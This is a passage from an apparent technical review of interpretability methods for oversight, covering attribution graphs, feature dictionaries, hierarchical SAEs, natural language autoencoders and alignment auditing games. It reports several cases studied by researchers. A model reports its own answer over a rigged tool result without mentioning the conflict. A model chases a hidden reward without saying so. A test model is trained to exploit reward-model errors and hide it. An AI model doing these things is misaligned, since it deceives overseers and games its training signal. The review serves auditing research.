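Completeness and replacement scores both improved as dictionaries grew, with large but diminishing returns. The type of dictionary mattered more. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders score higher partly because their features make routes shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, the average route had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones.

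Shorter routes are easier to read, but they remove detail. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into the first layer. The single-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the original model works the way the single-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful, much like the transcoder in the previous section that skipped a step.

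Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of a model's reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, and the graph included features related to refusal. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for oversight because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways.

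A larger dictionary of features would not reveal the computation that runs through attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked its choice to a feature that fires after "(b)" on the right answer. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that part of the computation ran through attention.

Larger dictionaries also split concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that fired on all of them. Individual features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. They say the level of detail they care about is often different from that of the features they find. A smaller transcoder might help, but it would capture less of the computation, so they keep the large one and merge related features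 by hand. They describe this as laborious and likely to lose information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, because a group labeled "say during" may contain different features for each prompt.

### How far people compress a graph

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) examined 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand, for short prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". On average, the annotators put 33.7 features into 6.6 groups. Patel and colleagues' own graphs had about 585 features at a similar stage, so the annotators probably showed around 6% of the features in theirs. A full annotation can take one to two hours.

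Some of the reduction comes from pruning, where the cost is easy to measure. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues counted the removed nodes as errors and got these results:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it almost nine times smaller and lowers its completeness by a third. After that, a person chooses what to include. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt. They don't measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams explain. In a trace of the rectangle problem, they might well leave out "mathematics".

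For the Dallas prompt, we can compare the eight automatic groups with a version that a person annotated on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs:

| | Person | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Features in boxes | 21 | 458 |
| Boxes | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful swaps | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

The automatic version covers much more of the computation with only three more boxes, because the extra features are grouped inside the boxes. To test whether the groups control the answer, Birardi and Paulo took a prompt about a city in another state, weakened the features for that city, its state and its capital, and added the corresponding features from the Dallas graph. A swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". Swaps using random features never succeeded, and swaps using the most influential features succeeded in at most 6 of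 49 cases.

The person's 21 features were therefore about as good for steering as the program's 458. The test was lenient for both sets, because a swap counted as a success if any combination of the three concepts worked, and the features for the other 49 states always came from the program. Still, a small diagram can identify a route that the model uses while omitting most of the computation. An overseer can conclude from it that "Texas" matters to the answer, but can't rule out that other things matter too.

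### Setting the number of features in advance

When researchers prune by share of influence, a complicated prompt produces a longer explanation. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) instead fixed a budget of 50 to 800 features per prompt, counting a feature once for each token where they kept it. They labeled only the features they kept, which saves money. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and they measured how much of its preference for the right name remained when only the selected features were working.

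With the best method tested, 50 features kept 30% of the preference in Llama 3.2 1B and 34% in Gemma 2 2B, while 200 features kept 43% and 55%. Results varied widely between prompts, especially on Gemma. Good selection clearly helps, because by a related measure about 4,000 randomly chosen active features were needed to match 100 selected ones. But even 200 features, far more than anyone would want to read, left about half of the behaviour unexplained.

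Ranking features one at a time can also discard some that matter only in combination. In one case, a feature for words starting with J fell just below the cut-off. It supported a later feature for given names, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. A version of the method that looks for such pairs did about as well with 50 features as the ordinary ranking did with 75.

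Chen and colleagues say that human comprehension deteriorates at 400 features or more, but they did not test this on people, and the photograph experiment suggests that reading slows down with far fewer. A fixed limit on the number of features suits an overseer with limited time, provided the explanation includes a figure for how much of the behaviour it recovers. Otherwise the overseer can't tell a list of 50 features that captures nearly everything from one that captures a third.

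### What should a program group by?

Hours of work per graph is too much for routine oversight, so several teams have automated the grouping. Their methods differ mainly in what they compare, which affects how broad the groups are.

ADAG compares attribution profiles. A neuron's profile records how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activity, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. If two neurons have an input similarity of $a$ and an output similarity of $c$, their overall similarity on a prompt is

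$$\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

with negative similarities set to zero. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so $a$ is 0.9, but their effects on the answer have little in common, so $c$ is 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.5, but this formula gives 0.18, so the program will tend to keep them apart. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the result is zero. This guards against the kind of mistake in the $3a - b$ example, where merging two features hid their opposite effects. In a test with 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with about 10% for a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups, and so decides how broad they are.

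Arora and colleagues also compared an expert's labels with a language model's for eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt. The two sets of labels were about equally good for predicting which words a group responded to (correlations of 0.78 for the expert's and 0.77 for the model's). The model's labels were better for predicting a group's effect on the answers (0.81 against 0.65). However, a language model made the predictions, and the labelling model could submit the best of 20 attempts.

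Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to four or five probe prompts, which a language model writes to resemble the original. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is", which suggested that it represented that word. On the probes it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital". Features with the same role and name form a group, so a group is usually about as broad as a single word. This works well for cities and states but less well for ideas that no single word covers. The method redirected the answer in 73% of swaps between US states, but in only 19% of swaps between paintings, where the model had to give the painter's first name.

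Patel and colleagues use the simplest approach. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature, then sorts the descriptions into groups. To control how broad the groups are, they instruct it to keep a distinction only if it bears on what the prompt asked or what the model predicted. On the Dallas prompt, the neighbouring southern states might share a group while Texas gets its own. Two groups with the same role should merge if keeping them apart doesn't help a reader understand the reasoning, but a group that promotes a word must never merge with a group that represents the concept. Each graph costs about 5 to 60 cents.

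One test compared these groups with the human ones by having a language model read a group's label and pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 93% for automatic ones, or 81% when the automatic groups were about as small as the human ones. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same descriptions, whereas people also consider what a feature does in the graph. A second test used passages that made the features fire, and accuracy was about 82% for both human and automatic groups. Two other AI judges gave similar results, but no people acted as judges.

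On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about states and half about countries, the method produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the program missed them, and in the third they were absent. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. This suggests that, at least on this simple task, the groups represented a step that the model used.

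### Tracing without a dictionary

ADAG uses neurons, even though a single neuron can respond to both citations and Korean text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a trace built from neurons need not be longer than one built from features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP layer, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Using each neuron's value before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating influence as well, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost fully for whether a verb agreed with its subject, as in "The parents are". That is about as few as with SAE features, and neurons need no dictionary, so they avoid reconstruction error and error nodes.

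The test sentences were short and followed four templates, so other behaviour may need many more neurons. Neurons are also harder to name than transcoder features. When Patel and colleagues ran their grouping method on the 100 capital prompts, it grouped only 22% of neurons, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For a prompt about Burlington, the feature graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. Using neurons leaves nothing out of the MLP layers, but many of them have no useful label, while with a transcoder an overseer doesn't know what is in the error nodes.

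Neuron groups can help explain why a model gives harmful advice. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to study a prompt in which a user complains of "ridiculous" advice and can't remember which of five pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful advice, such as taking all five, in 28% of its responses. Switching off 13 neurons that responded to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses, and 13% to 21% of those from the altered models were incoherent. If both sets had been in a broader group called "conversation about medicines", a reader would not have known that one reduced harmful advice and the other increased it.

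### When narrow features have to stay visible

Arithmetic shows that a tidy grouping can still be useless. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. On the first path, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 leads to features for sums that end in 5. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern wasn't perfect, since suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

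Patel and colleagues ran their method on Gemma 2 2B with about 200 addition prompts. It produced 1,885 groups of features, and an AI judge classed only 12 as naming a step in the arithmetic. About two-thirds named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and most of the rest were for saying a number. Yet the groups scored 87% in the test of picking out a group's features. That test measures whether the features in a group belong together, as features for digits do, not whether the group explains the answer.

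The loss probably starts with the descriptions of features. If a feature fires on years, prices and sums, a general description like "digits" is accurate but omits its role in addition. People can mislabel features similarly. Working only from example texts, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the second would also fit 37 + 58. They found such mistakes by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which was possible only because every case in arithmetic like this can be listed.

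During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers at its developer, Anthropic, noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one example. The user asked for help with a calculation whose answer is 491 and told the model to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

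The model might have misread the tool's output, or it might already have had its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" fired while the model was reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" fired on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, so the model had registered the tool's result, but the features matching its earlier answer had the stronger effect.

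The text explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the conflict and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test this interpretation, and the evidence comes from a single conversation.

If an analyst had merged the two features into one group called "numbers" or "say a number", the explanation would have been lost, because the group would have included both competitors. A feature for "about 490" would have been no better, since it would fire for both results. But the features didn't need to be as narrow as possible, because "ends in 1" and "ends in 2" would have been enough to separate the two answers.

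An explanation has to keep two features separate when they favour different answers that the overseer is trying to choose between, or when one supports an answer and the other opposes it. It may also need to separate features that fire at different positions in the prompt. In the tool case, it mattered that one number came from the question and the other from the tool. The method of Patel and colleagues ignores a feature's position in the prompt, so it could merge features that differ only in position.

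In the rectangle problem, features for the length and the width should not share a box, even if a label like "dimensions" would fit both. Several features for "metres" can probably share one. A reviewer with a finished diagram can check this by opening each box and looking for a feature that pushes the answer towards 5 while the others push it towards 8.

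## Can one explanation offer several levels of detail?

A reader can open a box only if someone has recorded which features are inside it. For a supernode, an analyst or a program has to record them again for every prompt. Several research groups have tried to build the levels of detail into the dictionary instead, so that any explanation drawn from it offers both a broad and a narrow view. Others get a broader view by using longer stretches of text, repeatedly grouping the nodes of a graph, or having a model describe activations in ordinary sentences.

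### Training small and large dictionaries together

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one SAE, like Russian nesting dolls. Their version for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features in a fixed order. The first 2,048 also have to rebuild the activation without help from the rest, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Training minimises the sum of the five reconstruction errors:

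$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the list of five sizes, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features. The full loss also has a term that revives features that have stopped firing. The loss has no sparsity penalty because a separate rule keeps only the strongest feature values in each batch of text, which fixes the average number of active features.

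A feature near the start of the order contributes to all five reconstructions, while a feature near the end contributes only to the last. Early features therefore reduce the loss most if they are useful on a lot of text, which favours broad concepts. Later features only need to add what the earlier ones missed, so they can be narrow.

The same loss discourages absorption. In the earlier example, the activation for a passage of algebra was $p + c$, with $p$ for mathematics and $c$ for algebra. Suppose each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss. An ordinary SAE lowers its loss by $\lambda$ if "mathematics" does not fire on algebra and one combined feature reconstructs the whole activation. But if the SAE also has an inner dictionary that contains only "mathematics", that dictionary has an error of 1 when the feature fires, because $c$ is missing, and an error of 2 when it does not. Absorption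 then adds 1 to the error and removes one $\lambda$ penalty, so it reduces the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1. In that case, the SAE could get the same loss by leaving algebra out.

The absorption rate on Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test, with 40 active features per token, was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a comparable ordinary one. Bussmann and colleagues also followed a feature for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, it fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily", but in one of 1,000 features it no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate Lily feature did so instead. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 features had both a Lily feature and a broad one that still fired on her name.

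The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison one layer later in the same model. Absorption fell from 51% with the ordinary SAE to 13% with the Matryoshka SAE, and reconstruction was slightly better.

Hedging is a bigger worry, because the innermost dictionary has only 2,048 features and small dictionaries tend to mix concepts that occur together. An overseer who starts at the broadest level therefore starts with the features most likely to blend two concepts under one label. Bussmann and colleagues report that their features separate concepts better, but some of their evidence comes from TPP and SCR, the two tests that Chanin later found unreliable. Also, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka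 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nothing in this kind of training guarantees that the same useful features will appear in the next run.

### Which narrow features belong under which broad one?

A Matryoshka SAE puts features in order but doesn't link them. To get from "mathematics" to "algebra", a reader needs to know that algebra belongs under mathematics. The usual way to find these links is to look for pairs in which the narrow feature fires only when the broad one does.

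That isn't enough, as *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows with two examples from GPT-2 Small. One feature fired mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". The usual method counted a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" as one of its narrower versions, because the time feature happened to be weakly active on those words too. Another feature had no clear meaning and fired on about 20% of all tokens, so often that most narrow features fired only when it did.

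The Tree SAE assigns each narrow feature one parent and sets the narrow feature to zero whenever the parent is inactive. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a set of narrow features runs only if the broad feature above it is active. Every link in such a design passes the usual test automatically, so passing is no evidence that the link makes sense. The design also creates a new risk for oversight, because if a "mathematics" feature fails to activate on a relevant passage, every feature beneath it will be inactive too.

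Cao and colleagues therefore tested the links in another way. They trained a linear probe to recognise the text on which a narrow feature fires, which gave them a separate estimate of the direction of that feature's concept. A link passed if the narrow feature and its parent were both among the five features closest to that direction. Links in the Tree SAE passed more often than links found in Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs, but some still failed.

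A tree also forces a choice when a concept has more than one parent. "Area of a rectangle" could go under geometry or under multiplication, and a reader who opens the wrong one won't find it. Shen and colleagues let each feature have no parent, one, or several. Their method accepts a set of parents if all of them are usually active when the narrow feature fires, if together they match its contribution better than other sets do, and if the narrow feature still adds something. The method then uses these links in further training to move content that belongs to a parent out of the narrow feature. One feature, for people appealing a court decision, has three parents: appeal courts, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. All three were active in 91% of the places where it fired.

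Shen and colleagues compared their links with those of four other methods on Gemma 2 2B, including HSAE, another tree design from 2026, and an ordinary SAE with links worked out after training. Each link had to pass three checks on text that none of the methods had used. The link had to still hold on the new text, the narrow feature had to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieved, and an AI judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B) had to agree from the labels that the link made sense.

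| | Link makes sense to the AI judge (features with one parent) | Passes all three checks (all links) |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' method | 77% | 70% |
| Ordinary SAE, links added afterwards | 69% | 41% |
| HSAE | 57% | 51% |
| Matryoshka SAE, arranged as a tree | 24% | 22% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | 19% |

The right-hand column favours the winning method, because the first two checks are close to the criteria that method uses to choose links. The left-hand column is fairer, and the method leads an ordinary SAE by only eight points there. The Tree SAE's last place also conflicts with the results of Cao and colleagues. The two teams used different models and tests, and each found that its own design did best, so I would not choose between these designs on this evidence. But both teams found many bad links in the methods they compared, so an overseer should treat links, like labels, as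 guesses.

In the graph that Shen and colleagues built, 65% of the 30,720 features had no parent and no children, so a reviewer who opens only broad features would never reach them.

Even when a broad feature is correctly linked to a narrower one, it may not activate when it should. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, list what a good hierarchy requires, including that a broad feature is active whenever a narrower one is, and that the two tend to grow stronger together. In SAEs trained on images, absorption often led to violations of these requirements. Sometimes the broad feature was inactive, and sometimes it only weakened as the narrow one grew stronger. Weakening alone could cause a summary that ranks concepts by strength to omit the broad concept in the clearest cases, where the narrow feature is strongest.

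### From a summary to the features beneath it

Suppose a reviewer of the rectangle problem has an explanation with three levels. Each number shows how much an item raises the model's score for 8, the wrong answer, relative to its score for 5. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Label | Push towards 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics | +2.0 |
| 1 | Units of length | +0.1 |
| 1 | Not explained | +0.4 |
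| 2 (under mathematics) | Algebra | +0.1 |
| 2 (under mathematics) | Geometry | +1.9 |
| 3 (under geometry) | Longer side | +3.1 |
| 3 (under geometry) | Shorter side | −1.2 |

At the first level, the reviewer sees that the model treated the text as a mathematics problem and that "mathematics" pushed it towards the wrong answer. Under "mathematics", nearly all of that push comes from geometry. Under "geometry", two features push towards different answers, and the one for the longer side has the stronger effect. The reviewer now has a specific theory that the model found both sides and reported the wrong one. Weakening "longer side" would test it. The reviewer has read seven lines, where a flat list from a wide dictionary might have had 40.

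The first step is the weak point, because anyone would expect the label "Mathematics" for this question and the reviewer has little reason to open the box. A display could help by showing the positive and negative totals separately, as +3.2 and −1.2 instead of +2.0. Strong effects in opposite directions are a reason to open a box, whatever its label.

The links can fail too. If "shorter side" had no parent, it would not appear under "geometry", and the reviewer might conclude that the model never represented the width. Its −1.2 would be counted in the "not explained" line, changing that line from +0.4 to −0.8. A careful reviewer would infer from that change that something outside the hierarchy favours the right answer. Reviewers should therefore be able to open the "not explained" line too and see the strongest features that belong to no box.

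### Features for passages instead of tokens

All the features so far describe one token at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on passages of 32 to 512 tokens, which they call chunks. They average a model's activations over the passage and describe the average with a single set of features. They tried three targets:

- **Mean-Chunk** rebuilds the average activation of the passage itself.
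- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document. Two neighbours often share a subject but not the exact wording, so this favours features for the subject.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both. All 65,536 features rebuild the passage, and the first half also predict its neighbour, so it has nested dictionaries like a Matryoshka SAE.

The team compared these with SAEs for single tokens, all trained on the same text and the same model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. An AI judge looked at ten passages that strongly activated each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. It counted a feature as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared an idea that no fixed phrase or punctuation mark could account for. By this measure, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE.

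A test on reasoning is more relevant to oversight, because Ma and colleagues had found that supposed reasoning features often respond only to words like "wait". Wang and colleagues looked for features that detect backtracking, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". When they removed the usual cue words from these passages, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original passages, covering five kinds of reasoning, one of the token-level SAEs did best, which fits the idea that token features depend on the cue words.

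The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on an AI judge. They took a passage and looked for its neighbour among passages of the same length, using pairs with few words in common. The neighbour was among the five closest matches 77% of the time with Cross-Chunk features, compared with 64% for the best token-level SAE.

A feature that covers a longer span of text does not necessarily represent a broader concept. A passage feature can be specific, such as one for appeals against a court ruling, and a token feature can be as broad as "punctuation". Averaging removes the position of whatever made the feature fire, so a single average over the rigged-tool conversation could not show which number came from the question and which from the tool. A reviewer could use passage features to decide where in a long conversation to look, and token features to find out what happened there. But the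 two kinds come from separate dictionaries, so nothing links a passage feature to particular token features.

### Coarsening a graph step by step

Attribution graphs can also have levels. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) start with a full graph of features, then group strongly connected nodes. They treat each group as a node in a smaller graph and repeat the grouping until only a few nodes remain. A small neural network then works back down through the levels. At each level, it predicts which groups matter for the task, and the search continues only inside those groups.

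The levels are there to speed up the search, and the method's final output is a single graph of individual features. These graphs had between 49 and 734 nodes. For Llama-70B doing modular arithmetic (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock), the graph had 347 nodes and kept 82% of the model's accuracy. Uddin and colleagues concede that a graph of this size may be too large for people to understand. An overseer might get more from the groups of features that the method uses along the way, but strongly connected features don't necessarily share a meaning. A feature that supports an answer and one that opposes it could be in the same group if the same earlier features drive both.

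The evidence for the method is weak. It leaves out attention, and the paper is inconsistent about speed. According to the text, the levels make the search efficient, but in the results table the search takes only 0.3 times as long without them. Repeated grouping doesn't depend on this paper, though. Any of the automatic grouping methods for attribution graphs could run again on its own groups, provided someone tests the larger groups as carefully as the smaller ones.

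### Explanations without a fixed dictionary

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, so nobody has to choose a dictionary's width. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

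$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser writes about it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's reconstruction of $h$ from that text. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by giving higher rewards to texts that lead to better reconstructions. The score is the fraction of variance explained, as for SAEs. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

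This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their scores kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which gives a starting score of 0.3 to 0.4 and a readable style. To check the finished explanations for hidden codes, they tried paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, so an overseer who asks for the short version loses some of the information about the activation.

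A single NLA explanation usually mixes several levels of detail. For a passage on Korean history, it might give the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), name a person and quote a phrase. To find out which levels to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims it could check against the text and judged how specific each one was and whether it was true. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. False claims were usually related to the text, such as one naming a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Haiku made some mistakes in its judgments.

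The researchers also ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim from the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted one claim at a time and measured the reconstruction again. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

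Both rules of thumb have limits. Broad claims are easier to get right, but they can be of little help to an overseer, just as the label "mathematics" did little to tell two faults apart. Repeated claims don't independently confirm each other, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and could lead the verbaliser to the same mistake.

More importantly, these tests cover only claims about the text. Anthropic's shorter account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), notes that a reader can catch invented details by checking the original text, but that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could work out what a model would plausibly be thinking and write that, even if the activation doesn't contain it. Nobody can tell from the explanation which part of the activation, if any, a claim came from.

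An intervention can test some of these claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

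A second experiment is more convincing because its edit didn't name the answer it produced, whereas adding something about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely even without a plan. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, odd answers increased more than they did after a random change. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

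NLAs are also slow. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for themes and confirming those themes by other means. In the rigged-tool case, narrow features in an attribution graph provided the confirmation. An NLA can therefore serve as the summary, with features as the level beneath, although its claims are often more specific than any feature that might confirm them.

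### Does it help people to see a summary first?

The evaluations of nested dictionaries, trees and passage features mostly relied on AI judges and automated scores. In tests with GPT-4o mini, the labels of Matryoshka features were about as accurate as those of ordinary ones, but Bussmann and colleagues leave how well people understand them to future work. Grandien and colleagues cite a user study by Wittenmayer and colleagues, which assessed graphs of linked features. A study like that can show whether people find a hierarchy sensible, but testing whether starting with a summary leads to better decisions would take a different experiment.

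The experiments with simpler explanations give some indirect support. In the photograph study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each extra concept added about 1.2 seconds to the time people took. At that rate, a flat list of 40 features would take 48 seconds to read, and the seven lines of the rectangle example would take about 8. Opening a box also takes time, perhaps about as long as looking up a concept's definition in the experiments with aliens. If each opening took 10 seconds, the two in the example would bring the total to 28 seconds, still well below 48. These rough figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that a summary saves time even for reviewers who open its boxes.

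The greater danger is that reviewers won't open the more detailed explanation. A neat summary could distract them, as the visible formula sometimes did in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Making their own estimate first seemed to protect people in those experiments, so it would be sensible to have reviewers work out the correct width, 5 metres, before they see any explanation of why the model answered 8.

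An experiment on summaries should include cases in which the broad labels look ordinary and the fault shows only in the narrow features under them. One group would see the broad labels and could expand them, another would see the same narrow features as a flat list, and a third would see only the broad labels. The researchers should record accuracy, time and which labels people expand. If reviewers in the first group miss these faults because they never expand "mathematics", the display needs to draw attention to the conflict under that label, and a better dictionary of features would not help.

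## Which level of detail has helped auditors find hidden behaviour?

Auditing games come close to the experiment on summaries described above. Researchers plant a fault in a model, give an auditor some tools, and see whether the auditor finds the fault. The auditor can be a team of people or an AI agent, and may be able to chat with the model, search its training data and read its active internal features. None of these games has directly compared broad concepts with narrow ones, but several record which concepts the auditor saw and whether those concepts led to the right answer.

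### One motive behind 47 habits

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a test model with a hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who audited it again in 2026, describe it as a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits errors in reward models. A reward model imitates human raters, and developers use its scores to train language models. If a reward model wrongly scores recipes higher for containing chocolate, a language model can score higher by adding chocolate, even if nobody wants it.

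Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly share. Some errors were harmless, such as the preference for chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

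The game therefore has two levels of detail: the model's individual habits and the broader motive behind them. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found one of the 47 habits, but wins only by finding the motive that explains them all.

People were the first to play the auditing game, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective without knowing in advance what to look for. This shows that people can succeed at such an audit, but not which level of detail helped them. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools let auditors win earlier versions of the game by helping them trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. The invented documents in that data discuss all the errors together, so an auditor who finds these documents doesn't have to work out the motive from narrow features.

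*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which made the game repeatable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a new agent from Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. They gave it different combinations of tools, including chat, SAE features, a search of the training data, and an NLA, which describes activations in sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports with a rubric that two researchers had tuned until it matched their own grades for 22 reports.

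Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Those without one found it in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The SAE gave the agents features for single habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for errors in reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's explanations of that answer, some of which described the chocolate as a case of "known reward model biases". The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already found to the broader concept of reward model errors, and did not help them find significantly more habits.

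The two tools differed in more than the breadth of their concepts, so this result may not show that broad concepts work better than narrow ones. The researchers trained the SAE on general text without the invented documents, so it may never have learned a feature for the broad concept. The NLA started as a copy of the test model, which had already learned from those documents. The SAE therefore probably did worse because it lacked the concept, and grouping its features more broadly might not have supplied it.

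The layer mattered too. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. The output of NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An auditor who tried only the later layer might have concluded that NLAs, too, show only narrow concepts.

The grading may also have helped the NLA. The researchers thought the 2025 game's rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. That seems reasonable, but some of the NLA's wins might not have counted under the old rubric.

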